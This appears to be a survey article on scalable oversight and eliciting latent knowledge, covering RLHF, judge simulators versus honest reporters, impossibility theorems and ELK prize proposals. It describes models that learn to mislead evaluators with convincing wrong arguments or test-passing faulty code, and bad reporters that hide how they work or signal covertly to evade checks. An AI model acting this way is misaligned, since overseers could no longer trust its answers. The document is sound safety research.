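# Scalable oversight methods that avoid imitating the judgements of human overseers

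## What goes wrong when an AI learns to give the answers its judges would give?

Scalable oversight is the branch of AI safety research that studies how to supervise an AI correctly on tasks that its human judges cannot reliably assess unaided. A judge is the person whose verdicts are used to train the AI, or a second AI model standing in for that person. Companies that build language models rely heavily on these verdicts.

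A model trained on judges' verdicts may learn to answer truthfully or to predict what the judges would say. These behaviours differ only where the judges are wrong, which is where a truthful answer would be most useful. Researchers have proposed several ways to get truthful answers without imitation. Some grade each label by how long the judge thought about it or how reliable the judge is. Others train on easy tasks and rely on the skill carrying over to hard ones. In amplification, a judge works with AI helpers that answer sub-questions, and in debate, two models argue for opposing answers and the judge picks a winner.

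### How human judgements train a model

The standard training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides into three stages. First, developers take a language model that has already learned to continue text and fine-tune it on demonstrations, which are example prompts paired with good responses. Second, the model produces several responses to each new prompt, people rank them, and developers use the rankings to train a reward model, a separate network that turns a prompt and a response into a single number r. Developers usually assume that a person prefers response A to response B with probability 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A))), so they fit the reward model to make the recorded preferences as likely as possible. Third, the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model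 towards higher scores, usually with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point.

The method is attractive because people can often recognise good behaviour that they could not specify. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot that learned a backflip from about 900 human comparisons between pairs of video clips, which took less than an hour of one person's time. The researchers also spent two hours writing their own formula for backflipping, and it produced a much less elegant flip.

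In another of their tasks, a robot was supposed to grasp an object but learned to place its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The team added thick white lines to the scene to help people judge depth, but this fix depended on somebody noticing the trick. The training relied entirely on a person's judgement of whether the hand held the object, as it would for whether a long proof is valid or a large program is free of bugs. When a task is too hard for the judge to assess correctly, the reward model still learns what the judge approves of, including the judge's mistakes. Replacing the human judge with an AI makes judgements cheaper, but *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that the trained model may then inherit the AI judge's biases.

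### The guarded diamond

The best-known version of the problem comes from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021). It imagines a building called the SmartVault, which holds a diamond and has so many sensors and actuators that its owner cannot operate them, so an AI does. The core of the AI is a predictor, which takes the camera footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and forecasts what the camera will show afterwards. People rate the forecast footage, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and the system searches for the actions whose forecast has the highest predicted rating.

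Some of those action sequences keep the diamond safe. Others let a thief swap it for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the forecast footage looks just as good. The predictor would struggle to forecast the footage correctly in those cases without tracking the tampering internally. Information like this, which a model has about a situation but its judges cannot observe or work out, is called latent knowledge.

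More cameras would help up to a point. Christiano and colleagues were unwilling to rely on them, partly because sufficiently sophisticated plans might defeat them all, and partly because an owner who has to keep adding sensors to guard against the vault's own AI is already in a bad position. An AI can also have latent knowledge when its overseer sees the same data. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes a drone whose operator receives the same laser-scanner readings as the drone's AI but cannot interpret them.

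The natural remedy is to give the predictor a component that answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" Developers train this component on situations simple enough for people to know the answer. Two very different components would do well in this training.

An honest reporter translates what the predictor has worked out into human terms. If the predictor keeps a value for what occupies each point in space, the honest reporter uses those values to find the diamond and give its location. A judge simulator uses only the footage and the actions to work out what a person who saw them would conclude, and gives that as its answer. When a thief carries the diamond off in full view, both answer that it is gone. If the thief first rigs the camera to show an untouched pedestal, the honest reporter still answers that the diamond is gone, but the judge simulator answers that it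 is there. With a judge simulator installed, the owner gains nothing by asking questions, because a plan that fools the person watching also produces reassuring answers.

Christiano and colleagues call the pair the "direct translator" and the "human simulator", and training proposals such as *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) still start from that distinction. The group counts an answer as a failure only if the model understands the question, the answer is plainly wrong, and the model knows it is wrong. For example, a model might correctly forecast the consequences of a theft while denying that the theft took place. This standard excludes borderline cases, where a strange answer might be an honest mistake.

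### Why confidently labelled questions do not settle the others

A developer who worries about bad labels might train only on questions that people can answer reliably. Christiano's *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* (2021) examines this plan. Its example is an AI that makes money for its owner and also answers questions about the world. If the AI buys a stock because it expects a merger, the owner would like to know about the merger. So the developers train the model on questions with dependable answers and hope that it will answer the rest the same way.

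However, training scores the model only on the collected questions, and the judge's answer to each of these is true. The honest reporter and the judge simulator therefore get the same score, and adding more questions of the same kind doesn't change this. How the model answers the remaining questions then depends on which of the two the learning algorithm finds more readily.

Christiano sees reasons why a model might learn either to report what it understands or to simulate its judges. The model already has to understand the situation to do its job, so it may naturally learn a simple translation of that understanding into language. But a model that makes money among people may also need to predict them, and it could reuse that ability to predict its judges, while putting its own picture of the world into words might require a new ability. Any predictable errors that survive the filtering would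 make the judge simulator the more likely result.

Changing the scoring rule does not obviously help. If the developers reward whatever a panel approves after discussion, instead of agreement with one person's answer, the corresponding bad policy predicts what the panel will approve. Christiano calls the general case the "instrumental policy", which answers well only because good answers score well. It will start answering badly wherever the scoring no longer distinguishes good answers from bad ones.

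The argument shows that the training data do not determine whether a model becomes a judge simulator, but it does not estimate how often a real model would. Christiano reported that many optimistic machine-learning researchers expected capable models to generalise honestly. Friedl and colleagues have since proved that no training strategy that relies on feedback and looks only at behaviour can guarantee honesty, even when the feedback is perfect, though such a strategy may still work well in practice.

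### Noise, systematic error and persuasion

Judges make different kinds of error, which call for different remedies. A tired rater who clicks the wrong button makes a random error. If five raters each have an independent 80 per cent chance of being right, their majority is right about 94 per cent of the time. A model also cannot learn to reproduce errors that follow no pattern. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) treats RLHF as the statistical problem of inferring a hidden reward function from noisy human preferences, a description that fits random errors well.

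Majority voting works badly for the SmartVault because if the same camera trick fools all five raters, they will unanimously give the wrong answer. A judge simulator can learn such systematic errors and will outscore an honest reporter on exactly those examples. Even a low error rate can be too high. Christiano and colleagues estimate that if an honest reporter needs 10,000 examples to learn its task, the error rate must be well below one in 10,000 for training to be safe. They nonetheless considered bad data more tractable than the deeper problem that, even with perfect data, the simulator and the honest reporter score equally well.

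Unlike noise and systematic error, persuasion makes the judges' error rate depend on the model. Each round of training favours the responses that won approval, and the wrong responses that win approval are those whose faults are hard to see. This requires no intention to deceive. The robot hand had none, and arrived at its pose because that pose scored well. A developer who found the judges' accuracy acceptable before training could therefore be badly misled about their accuracy afterwards.

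### An experiment on approval, and what became of it

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured that change with real people, using two tasks that have correct answers. In one, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a given problem. The models had about seven billion parameters each, which was small for the time.

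For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models. One imitated people's evaluations of answers and arguments for this task, and the other was trained on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare chatbots. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests, after a pilot study showed that evaluators mostly checked programs with a few simple tests of their own. They then hired 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience to judge outputs from before and after RLHF, without telling them which was which. Readers had three minutes per item, and programmers had ten.

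Approval rose after training by 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points, depending on the setting, while correctness barely moved. The people also became worse judges:

| Setting | Judges' error rate, before → after RLHF | Wrong outputs that judges accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
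| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's output and wrote slightly more tests for it, so laziness does not explain the result. Training had changed the wrong answers. Before training, a bad argument might begin by defending one answer and end by defending the other. Afterwards, bad arguments were more consistent, and their invented quotations and statistics were more relevant. Wrong programs had become harder to read, and they passed every test the evaluators wrote, whereas earlier ones had tended to fail the first. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the models misled people far less often.

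These figures need a large correction. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the original code and found that it cut the reading passages from an average of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments) to a few hundred during training. They estimate that 86 to 88 per cent of examples no longer contained enough of the story to determine the answer. The reward models received none of the story. When they reran the original setup, the trained model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98 per cent of the time.

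Chandna and colleagues then repeated the general-reward version with full passages, a newer model that could fit them, and some smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent, whereas in the original it had stayed at around 50. When they restored the truncation but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance. The original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return, however, so that pattern looks fragile as well. The original team replied that they had limited the information by design, because real evaluators have limited information too, but the paper does not mention this.

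The critique also has limits. It reruns only one of the three settings and does not repeat the human study. In the programming task, truncation affected only about a third of the prompts. The table therefore records something that happened to real evaluators, but it is weak evidence that ordinary RLHF has the same effect. It is even weaker evidence about latent knowledge, because in the reading task the model usually had no way of knowing the right answer and so could hardly have been withholding it. The model learned to sound right on questions that neither it nor its reward model could get right except by luck.

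Later experiments have found similar pressure using other methods. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF raised the share of responses with a perfect evaluator rating to more than 80 per cent. On a benchmark of marketplace conversations, it also increased empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering, which means misleading people with statements that are literally true. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) tests a more extreme case, in which a model is rewarded only for shifting the belief of a simulated listener. With a stubborn listener, one model's fabricated claims rose from about one per game to more than six within 100 training steps. The listener was not a person, and no company would knowingly train a product that way, so the experiment is more useful as an illustration of what happens when a model is rewarded for changing beliefs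 and nothing else constrains it.

People may not learn to distrust an unreliable model unless they find out when it is wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants answered 30 questions on topics such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI assistant that the researchers had instructed to argue for the right or the wrong answer. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they came to trust the always-right assistant 67 per cent of the time and the always-wrong one 21 per cent. Without that feedback, the always-wrong assistant persuaded them in 48 per cent of cases and the always-right one in 38 per cent. Because the researchers told the assistant which answer to argue for, the study tested human judges and not the effects of training on models. But judges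 also lack this feedback when a task is too hard to check.

### Strengthening the judge or relying on generalisation

One of two broad responses is to strengthen the judge until the verdicts are trustworthy again, by giving people AI assistants that criticise an answer, break a question into parts or argue the other side. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Leike, 2024) states the premise these schemes share, that evaluating a piece of work should be easier than producing it. If so, a judge with some help can supervise a model that outperforms the judge, and the helpers' work is in turn easier to check.

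The other is to accept that the judge is weak and rely on generalisation, training the model on imperfect or easy labels so that it learns the underlying task without the judge's limitations. Leike described early experiments that trained a large model on a small model's labels. The large model did noticeably better than the small one on standard language tasks, but hardly better at predicting which responses people prefer, which is the task that matters for RLHF. Leike took this as some evidence that ordinary human ratings will no longer be enough once models surpass the raters, but conceded that people may make different errors from small models.

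Many writers use "scalable oversight" to mean only strengthening the judge. Ansh, in a post on the forum LessWrong, treats strengthening the judge and relying on generalisation as answers to the same problem and recommends combining them. For instance, a rater could use AI critiques to compare two responses, and the developers could then train only on the comparisons the rater felt confident about. Each approach helps where the other falls short. A stronger judge can label more questions correctly, but some questions will always remain beyond it, and the model's behaviour on those depends on how it generalises. Generalisation, in turn, has to start from correct labels.

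As of late 2026, neither approach has solved the problem. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds progress in limited scenarios but no documented case of a leading laboratory using scalable oversight protocols of this kind in production. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) judges that more capable models have also been better aligned on several measures, but that this improvement has not kept up with the rising stakes. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* is more pessimistic and attributes the misbehaviour of present systems mainly to how developers grade hard-to-check tasks during training. This is a researcher's interpretation of the evidence, not a measurement, but if it is right, the weakness of judges is already a central problem as well as a future one.

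Specialists disagree widely about how hard the rest will be. According to gustaf (2026) in *Transcript*, Eliezer Yudkowsky said in a public debate in August 2026 that current human institutions cannot align superhuman AI. Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the new organisation Resolution, showed by the height of his raised hand that he strongly disagreed.

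## Can training be arranged so that honesty wins over predicting the judge?

The proof by Friedl and colleagues that feedback on behaviour cannot guarantee honesty rests on two theorems. The stronger one shows that the judge simulator wins if judges make predictable mistakes during training, and the weaker one shows that it might still win if they make none. Most proposals for training honest models try to exploit the possibility, left open by the weaker theorem, that honesty wins.

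### The two impossibility theorems

The group represents training as a causal influence diagram, in which circles stand for facts about the world, squares for decisions and diamonds for the score that training is meant to raise. Arrows show what influences what, and an arrow into a decision marks information the decision-maker can see. In their simplest example, an AI reads a report of temperature, rainfall and wind speed and answers questions about the weather. Sunshine affects these measurements, so the AI may be able to infer it. But the developers have no record of the sunshine, so the diagram cannot contain an arrow from sunshine to the score.

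Friedl and colleagues call an answer honest if the model considers it the most probable one, and truthful if it is correct. A football referee who relies on a usually reliable linesman makes an honest but not truthful call when the linesman is wrong. The theorems concern "robustly capable" agents, which find the highest-scoring way to answer no matter how their circumstances change. For example, if a wind gauge jams at zero and the score depends on the real wind, such an agent stops repeating the gauge's reading.

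For a sufficiently capable agent with enough information, honest answers and true answers are the same, so developers who could always reward the truth would also reward honesty. In practice, developers can only reward agreement with a judge. The diagram therefore includes a judge, who makes a best guess from the available evidence and awards a point if the AI's answer matches it.

Theorem 5.1 states that if the judge makes learnable mistakes in training, every robustly capable agent is a judge simulator. The judge makes learnable mistakes if, for at least one question, the AI's best guess about the judge's verdict differs from its best guess about the truth. The score rewards matching the verdict, so the best-scoring answer is whatever the judge will probably say. A robustly capable agent gives that answer even when it believes another.

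The paper's example is a model that learns from an engineer's labels to tell correct code from faulty code. To illustrate the theorem with invented numbers, suppose the engineer labels 10,000 programs and gets 300 wrong, always because the program fails only on an empty input, which the engineer never tries. An honest reporter that detects these faults differs from the engineer's labels on 300 programs and scores 97 per cent. A judge simulator passes those programs, as the engineer did, and scores 100 per cent. If the developers leave the 300 programs out of the training data, both models score 100 per cent. If the 300 mistakes were random slips instead, neither model could predict them and both would score about 97 per cent.

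If the developers leave out the mislabelled programs, Theorem 5.2 applies instead of Theorem 5.1. The judge then makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, for example on code written to hide its faults. If the training strategy is also indifferent between robustly capable agents, it may produce a judge simulator, because the simulator and the honest reporter score equally well throughout training.

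Friedl and colleagues call a strategy "indifferent" between two agents if, for all the developers know, the training algorithm could output either. The theorem's conclusion follows almost immediately from this definition, and it is partly a statement about what developers don't know. Real training algorithms favour some solutions over others, and if developers knew that theirs favoured honest reporters, the theorem would not cover their strategy. The theorem also doesn't estimate how likely training is to produce a simulator.

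Theorem 5.1 has a firmer conclusion but needs more assumptions. The AI's answer must affect nothing except its score, so the theorem doesn't cover persuasion, where an answer changes the judge's verdict. The best way of answering must also depend on the state of the world, and the theorem then holds in "almost all" environments. It applies only to agents that get the highest possible score, so in the coding example, a model that stopped learning at 97 per cent could still be honest without contradicting the theorem.

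The framework assumes that the AI and its developers divide the world into the same variables and that every question clearly refers to one of them. Friedl and colleagues acknowledge that without this assumption it may be hard even to define an honest answer.

Economists have ways to make honesty the best strategy. In a sealed-bid auction where the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, bidders do best by bidding what the object is worth to them. Friedl and colleagues explain that this does not carry over to AI training, because the auction works by actually giving the winner the object, while a deployed AI receives no reward for an honest answer. Training therefore has to produce a model that stays honest without a reward.

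### Christiano's three-step proposal

In 2021 Christiano proposed a training method meant to favour honesty over predicting the judge, in response to a worry about simplicity. Learning algorithms tend to favour simple solutions, and one way to measure a model's simplicity is to count the bits, or yes-or-no choices, needed to write it down. On this view, each extra bit halves the probability that training will arrive at the model, other things being equal.

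An honest reporter and a judge simulator both need a detailed picture of the world, which Christiano supposed would take a trillion bits. The honest reporter also needs rules for translating that picture into language, perhaps another 10,000 bits. If the picture already includes predictions of what people will say, the simulator only has to look up the predicted answer, which might take 1,000 bits. These numbers are illustrative, but they show how the simulator could win when both models fit the data perfectly.

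The proposal's first step is meant to recover the 9,000-bit difference. Developers train a network with two outputs, one giving honest answers and the other predicting the judge's. They first specify both outputs and the half of the picture of the world that leaves out how people answer questions. They then fill in the rest, accepting only versions in which the two outputs agree on questions that the judge gets right.

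Very few randomly chosen versions of humanity would use language correctly, so once this condition rules out the rest, choosing among those that remain takes fewer bits. If one version in 2^10,000 passes, the choice takes 10,000 fewer bits. Specifying the two outputs together takes 11,000 bits, so the net total is 1,000 bits, the same as for the simulator alone. In effect, the translation rules add nothing to the total, because they already contain much of the information about how people use words.

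That only produces a tie. To break it, Christiano supplemented the quick way of labelling, asking a person, with a careful method that uses extra camera footage, several people's answers and help from AI models. The training data include some questions that the quick method gets wrong but the careful one gets right, so a model that simulates the quick method no longer fits the data. A model could still simulate the careful method, but Christiano expected this to take more bits, because that method includes AI helpers about as complicated as the model being trained.

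| Candidate | Bits needed beyond the picture of the world | Fits the corrected labels? |
|---|---|---|
| Honest reporter alone | 10,000 | Yes |
| Simulator of quick labels | 1,000 | No |
| Simulator of careful labels | 2,000 | Yes |
| Honest reporter paired with a simulator of quick labels | 11,000 − 10,000 = 1,000 | Yes |

The last step deals with the errors that remain in the labels. Under Theorem 5.1, even a few learnable errors would give the simulator a higher score. Developers would therefore compare pairs of the model's own answers and update it only when one answer is unambiguously worse, instead of training it to reproduce the judge's answers. Suppose a judge counting the chairs in a room misses one that is hidden from view. The judge's error does no harm if the model also misses the chair. It matters only if the model gives the right count and the judge confidently marks it as worse.

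Comparing answers also avoids requiring the model to match the judge's wording, an advantage a reader raised in the comments on *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*. A question usually has many correct answers in different words, and a model needs a good understanding of how the judge thinks to match the judge's wording. In reply, Christiano offered the rule about unambiguously worse answers as a partial remedy, but added that it still had many problems and that the whole task might not be soluble. Even if the rule worked perfectly, it would only restore the tie in Theorem 5.2, and the other two steps would still have to break that tie.

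Hubinger's *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers* (2021), which grew out of work with Christiano, examines the first step in detail. Hubinger thought it very plausible that the original worry was unfounded, because a model of the world that includes people must already contain a lot of information about language, which an honest reporter could reuse. The argument would fail if the model represented people as collections of neurons, since it would be hard to extract the meanings of words from them. It would also fail if the easiest way to reuse people's language also copied their mistakes.

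Assuming the worry is justified, Hubinger looked for a dishonest model that could exploit the same discount. The discount comes from a condition that rules out most ways of completing the model, and a dishonest model can impose a different condition. It might require its picture of the world to predict one half of every training input from the other half. Very few pictures pass that test, so the discount is enormous. An honest model could add the same test, but the test might already force the picture to contain most of what there is to know about language. Requiring the two outputs to agree would then increase the discount very little, no longer enough to offset the translation rules.

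Hubinger considered this probably the most damaging objection to the original version and tried to repair it by checking agreement on every conceivable input, not just those in the training data. But people are wrong about some inputs, and an honest answer should differ from theirs in those cases. The check therefore has to apply only where a person would understand the question. A model can then pass by representing people as understanding nothing, so that the check never applies. Hubinger called this the "rocks for brains" problem and judged it essentially fatal to the repaired version, unless developers could identify a large set of basic questions without reference to what people understand. Some of the other objections looked easier to fix with a different network design.

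*Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches* (Christiano, 2021) describes a separate difficulty. An AI's concepts may be quite different from a person's. For example, it might have no concept of a tree and classify plants in some other way. An honest reporter would then need a dictionary to translate the AI's concepts into human ones. A judge simulator could do without the dictionary by predicting what a camera would show and then reasoning from the footage as a person would. This requires a model of human reasoning, but that model might be simpler than the dictionary.

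Christiano called this argument shaky and thought the dictionary might be simple after all. These objections weaken particular versions of the proposal in theory, but they do not show that a real network would learn to simulate its judges. Nobody knows how many bits either model would need, or how closely what a network learns depends on that count.

### Penalising the wrong kind of reporter

In their report on the SmartVault, Christiano and colleagues test training methods with a game. A "builder" proposes a method, and a "breaker" describes a possible world in which it would produce a bad "reporter", the component that answers questions. A single plausible counterexample defeats the method, even if it is unlikely. The group chose this strict standard because a method that works on AI with human-level ability might stop working soon afterwards, leaving no time to find another. A defeated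 method may still work in practice, and they expected a practical attempt to use many of the ideas they had rejected.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" first looks for training data that would expose a reporter that only simulates a human judge. In one setup, a person operates the vault, tries to fool a second person who is watching, and then labels the result. If the camera has a hundred software flaws that a person might think of, the operator knows which one the plan exploits, but the watcher may never consider it. A reporter that simulates the watcher would therefore give wrong answers and be penalized. But training could instead produce a reporter that simulates a more thorough watcher, who checks all hundred flaws. That reporter would make no mistakes in training but would still miss an attack based on physics that no person understands. AI assistants would help the watcher catch more attacks,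 but the vault's AI may still have information that the assisted watcher lacks.

The group then turned to the reporter's internal workings. Developers can add a penalty to the training score, so that training favours the reporter with the lower penalty when two give equally good answers. Complexity is an obvious thing to penalise, because a judge simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning, whereas an honest reporter needs only a translation for each concept in the question.

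The counterexample is a very large predictor. As the predictor grows, the simulator of human reasoning stays the same size, but the honest reporter's translation may become more complicated. If the predictor represents the world through low-level physics, the honest reporter may have to work up through fields, atoms, molecules and solid objects before it can count the people in a room. At some size, the simulator could become simpler than the honest reporter. Whether this happens in real networks is an open empirical question.

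A penalty on computation time looks more promising. The simulator has to reason from the footage to a conclusion every time, while the honest reporter can reuse what the predictor has already worked out. But if the predictor has ten trillion variables, even looking up an answer could take a lot of computation, and simulating a person might take less if the training questions required only easy reasoning. Harder questions would help only if the honest reporter could answer them with less computation than the simulator. Some questions, such as one about an encrypted message, might be too hard for both. Christiano and colleagues found this counterexample less convincing than the others and left open the possibility that a well-chosen set of questions would favour honesty.

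Developers could also penalise reporters for relying on "downstream" variables, those that the predictor calculates late. The predictor has to calculate that a thief takes the diamond before it can calculate what the camera shows later. An honest reporter can answer once the theft has been calculated, but a simulator also needs the later footage, which might include a clue such as a tear in a fake screen.

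To defeat this penalty, the group imagined a thief who first tampers with the camera and then steals the diamond only if nobody will ever find out. After the tampering, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but the thief may or may not take it. A reporter that stops as soon as it can determine either what is true or what people will believe can then answer "safe". It uses fewer late variables than the honest reporter, and its answer is wrong if the thief takes the diamond. Early variables therefore do not always favour honesty, but a real model would learn the shortcut only if it helped during training.

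A simulator only needs to find the video in the predictor, so it would work with many different predictors, whereas an honest reporter depends on the details of one. The group considered penalising reporters that work with too many predictors. A bad reporter could avoid the penalty by memorising a description of its own predictor and giving nonsense answers when connected to any other. This would take little information if the predictor were easy to describe, as a simulation of many atoms obeying a few laws might be. The penalty may still help with predictors that take a lot of information to describe.

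Developers could also compare answers across situations. If a reporter mentions tampering when it is obvious but denies it in an almost identical scene where it is hidden, people might suspect that the reporter is a simulator. A more sophisticated bad reporter would keep its answers consistent under every check people can apply. Christiano and colleagues suspected that some such strategy always exists, but said their argument was far from conclusive. Such a strategy might take so much computation that honesty would be easier.

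At the end of 2021, Christiano estimated about a 50 per cent chance that a worst-case solution exists and a 25 per cent chance of major progress within a year. Four and a half years later, Friedl and colleagues formalised the problem but did not offer a solution.

### The 2022 contest

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center, the organisation behind the SmartVault report, offered prizes for new ideas. According to its *ELK prize results*, it received 197 proposals and gave 32 of them prizes of $5,000 to $20,000. Each winning proposal survived every counterexample published so far, but the organisers usually found a new one, so a prize did not mean that the proposal solved the problem.

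A judge simulator gives the same answer whenever the footage looks the same, so some entrants suggested rewarding reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's internal state. But a simulator can earn this reward by using the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick a situation that fits the footage, then describing it. Its answers then vary but are no more accurate. The proposal comes close to failing outright, because the only new assumption the organisers needed was that the simulator is simpler and faster than an honest reporter.

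The most common prize-winning idea was to reward the reporter when its answers helped a second AI with another task, such as guessing the predictor's internal state. The simplest version fails because the reporter can pass information to the second AI through its choice of words. Better versions allow only a few possible answers and require them to be consistent with one another. The reporter could still encode information in its answers about facts that the footage does not settle, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon. Developers could exclude irrelevant questions, but where tampering is possible, the footage also fails to settle many relevant ones. The Alignment Research Center conceded that encoding information efficiently in this way might not always be feasible, so the counterexample shows little more than that the method is not guaranteed to work.

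A similar proposal would reward answers that help a person predict the rest of the video. A simulator may do better than an honest reporter under this scheme. It has access to the predicted video and can tailor its answers to how people expect the world to work, so that a person reasoning from them predicts the video well. The organisers noted that a simulator would need extra computation to make its answers match future footage, but this reintroduced the earlier problem of a thief who determines what people will believe before stealing anything.

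Other entrants tried to detect judge simulators directly. A simulator presumably contains a model of how people think, so developers could test whether another AI can use the reporter's internal workings to predict human behaviour, and penalise the reporter if it can. The organisers replied that a simulator could be deliberately obfuscated, meaning rewritten to produce the same outputs while hiding how it works. It would then give the same misleading answers and still pass the test. Many experts think it plausible that a strong form of obfuscation is possible, where someone who has the program can do little with it except run it.

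The penalty itself would encourage training to produce a scrambled simulator, however unlikely that might otherwise seem, because it applies only to plain ones. If simulating a person takes much less computation than honest translation, the scrambled version may take less too. Developers therefore can't treat a failure to find a model of human thinking as proof that the reporter lacks one. The test could still catch unscrambled simulators, but the counterexample doesn't show how common those would be.

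Sam Marks's winning entry relied on continuity. In a hypothetical series of robberies, the thief puts up a fake screen faster each time, until it goes up between two camera frames. An honest reporter describes all the robberies in much the same way. A simulator reports the theft until the screen goes up too fast to see, then reports that the diamond is safe. Developers could penalise a reporter when its answer jumps like this but the predictor's internal state has barely changed.

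This proposal works only if similar internal states represent similar situations. A predictor might store its knowledge as sentences, where inserting "not" is a tiny change that reverses the meaning and so changes the honest answers sharply. The guarantee fails if such a predictor is possible, even if real predictors don't work this way. The proposal might still be useful for predictors with smoother internal representations.

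Several winners proposed limiting how much of the predictor the reporter can see. If the reporter chooses which parts to read, the plan fails again in the example of the thief who tampers first, because working out what people will believe may require fewer parts than working out what is true. If the developers choose the parts in advance, an honest reporter may not find what it needs, because a predictor could store the same kind of fact in different places at different times.

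A more elaborate version compresses the predictor's state, keeping enough information to answer questions but too little to reconstruct the footage. In principle, the most efficient compressor would simulate a person and store only that person's conclusions, including any mistakes. The most direct way to do this requires listing every possible world, which is far too slow to be practical. The organisers were unsure whether a practical shortcut exists, and agreed that compression makes it harder for a bad reporter to succeed.

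Abram Demski's proposal would test reporters on counterfactual predictor states. The developers start with an ordinary case in which the diamond is safe and look for the smallest change to the predictor's internal state that makes the reporter answer that the diamond is gone. They then rerun the later parts of the predictor's calculation and ask more questions. The reporter has no information about the change, but the developers do, because they specified it. If the diamond is gone in the altered case but the video still shows it, a reporter that predicts an ordinary viewer's judgement will answer that it is safe, and the developers will catch the mistake, even in situations too complicated for a person to work out from the footage.

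The test requires developers to change one of the reporter's answers without disturbing much else, which they may struggle to do if the answer draws on facts scattered throughout the predictor. A bad reporter could also use part of the predictor's internal state as a secret signal. It would simulate an ordinary viewer when the signal looked normal, and when the signal had changed, read it as a message such as "pretend the diamond is gone". Changing the signal might be the smallest alteration that produces the requested answer. The search would then select it, and the reporter would answer every follow-up question consistently. Adding random noise might erase the message, but a reporter could store copies in many places, and the noise might disrupt honest answers too. The organisers described how such a reporter could exist, but did not show that training would produce one.

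Other entrants relied less on the reporter's internal workings. Some proposed training reporters in sequence for gradually stronger predictors, and others proposed extrapolating from a series of increasingly careful human judgements.

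## Can decision time show a model what longer thought would conclude?

To predict what people would conclude after more careful thought, a model needs data on how their judgements change as they take more care. Time is the easiest part of care to record. A person might judge a claim after twenty seconds, then again after one minute and nine minutes. A model that learned the pattern across many people and claims could then predict their judgements after a week, longer than anyone in the data had spent. If thinking tends to correct mistakes, these predictions should contain fewer mistakes than the judgements the model was trained on.

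The target is a slow judgement, the verdict a person reaches after long thought, research or discussion. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) gives a reason to aim for this by treating human values as roughly whatever leads people to choose one option over another, "suitably corrected by reflection". But slow judgements are too expensive to collect by the million, whereas clicks and likes cost almost nothing. In *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning* (2018), Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues give the example of a video lecture that seems useful at first glance but contains errors that take five hours of fact-checking to find. They also quote a rule of thumb based on decision time from the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who thought AI could probably automate anything a typical person does in under a second. They asked whether quick, cheap judgements could help a model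 with tasks that take much longer.

### Estimates and political claims

Evans, in *Predicting Slow Judgment*, a 2017 talk about the project's pilot study, wrote a person's verdict on statement x after time t as h(x; t), and the verdict after long deliberation as h*(x). The talk illustrated the data with a judge called Alice, who gives the probability that each statement is true:

| Statement | 20 s | 60 s | 320 s | 540 s | Long deliberation |
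|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romney cut Massachusetts's government | 50% | 40% | 20% | 25% | 0% |
| Rubio skipped 18 defence votes | 50% | 55% | 55% | 90% | 100% |
| The Keynesian response is right | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 20% |

In the first two rows, Alice's early verdicts lean towards her final one. In the third, nine minutes of thought give no indication of her final verdict, so to predict it a model would have to rely on other people's verdicts or on its own understanding of the question.

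For the pilot, the team recruited 250 paid participants for each of two tasks. In the "Fermi" task, people judged without looking anything up whether one quantity was smaller than another, such as whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kilograms. In the "Politifact" task, they used a search engine to judge whether a political statement was true, and the team took the verdicts of professional fact-checkers as correct. Accuracy on Fermi questions rose from 59 per cent at the shortest time limit to 79 per cent at the longest, and accuracy on political ones rose from 56 to 65 per cent. Guessing would have scored about 50 per cent.

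Evans and colleagues then collected about 25,000 judgements on over 4,000 questions from more than 800 people, mostly volunteers. They had found it hard to pay online workers in a way that encouraged effort without encouraging them to look up the answers to Fermi questions. For a Fermi question, each volunteer gave a probability within 15 seconds and could revise it during the next 60 seconds and again during a further 180. For political statements, the periods were 30, 90 and 360 seconds.

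The researchers hid some of the slow judgements and tested how well several algorithms predicted them. In the hardest version, only 3 per cent of the pairings of a person with a question in the training data kept their slow judgement. Two of the algorithms, nearest neighbours and matrix factorisation, came from collaborative filtering, the technique that recommends films by comparing viewers' ratings. The team applied them by treating the same person at a different time limit as a different person. Neural versions learned a description of each person and question and produced a sequence of verdicts over time. A simpler regression pooled everyone's answers to a question and fitted a trend, ignoring who had given them. The table shows the mean squared error, so lower numbers are better:

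| Method | Politifact, all slow labels | Politifact, 3% of them | Fermi, all slow labels | Fermi, 3% of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 0.127 | 0.133 | 0.115 | 0.134 |
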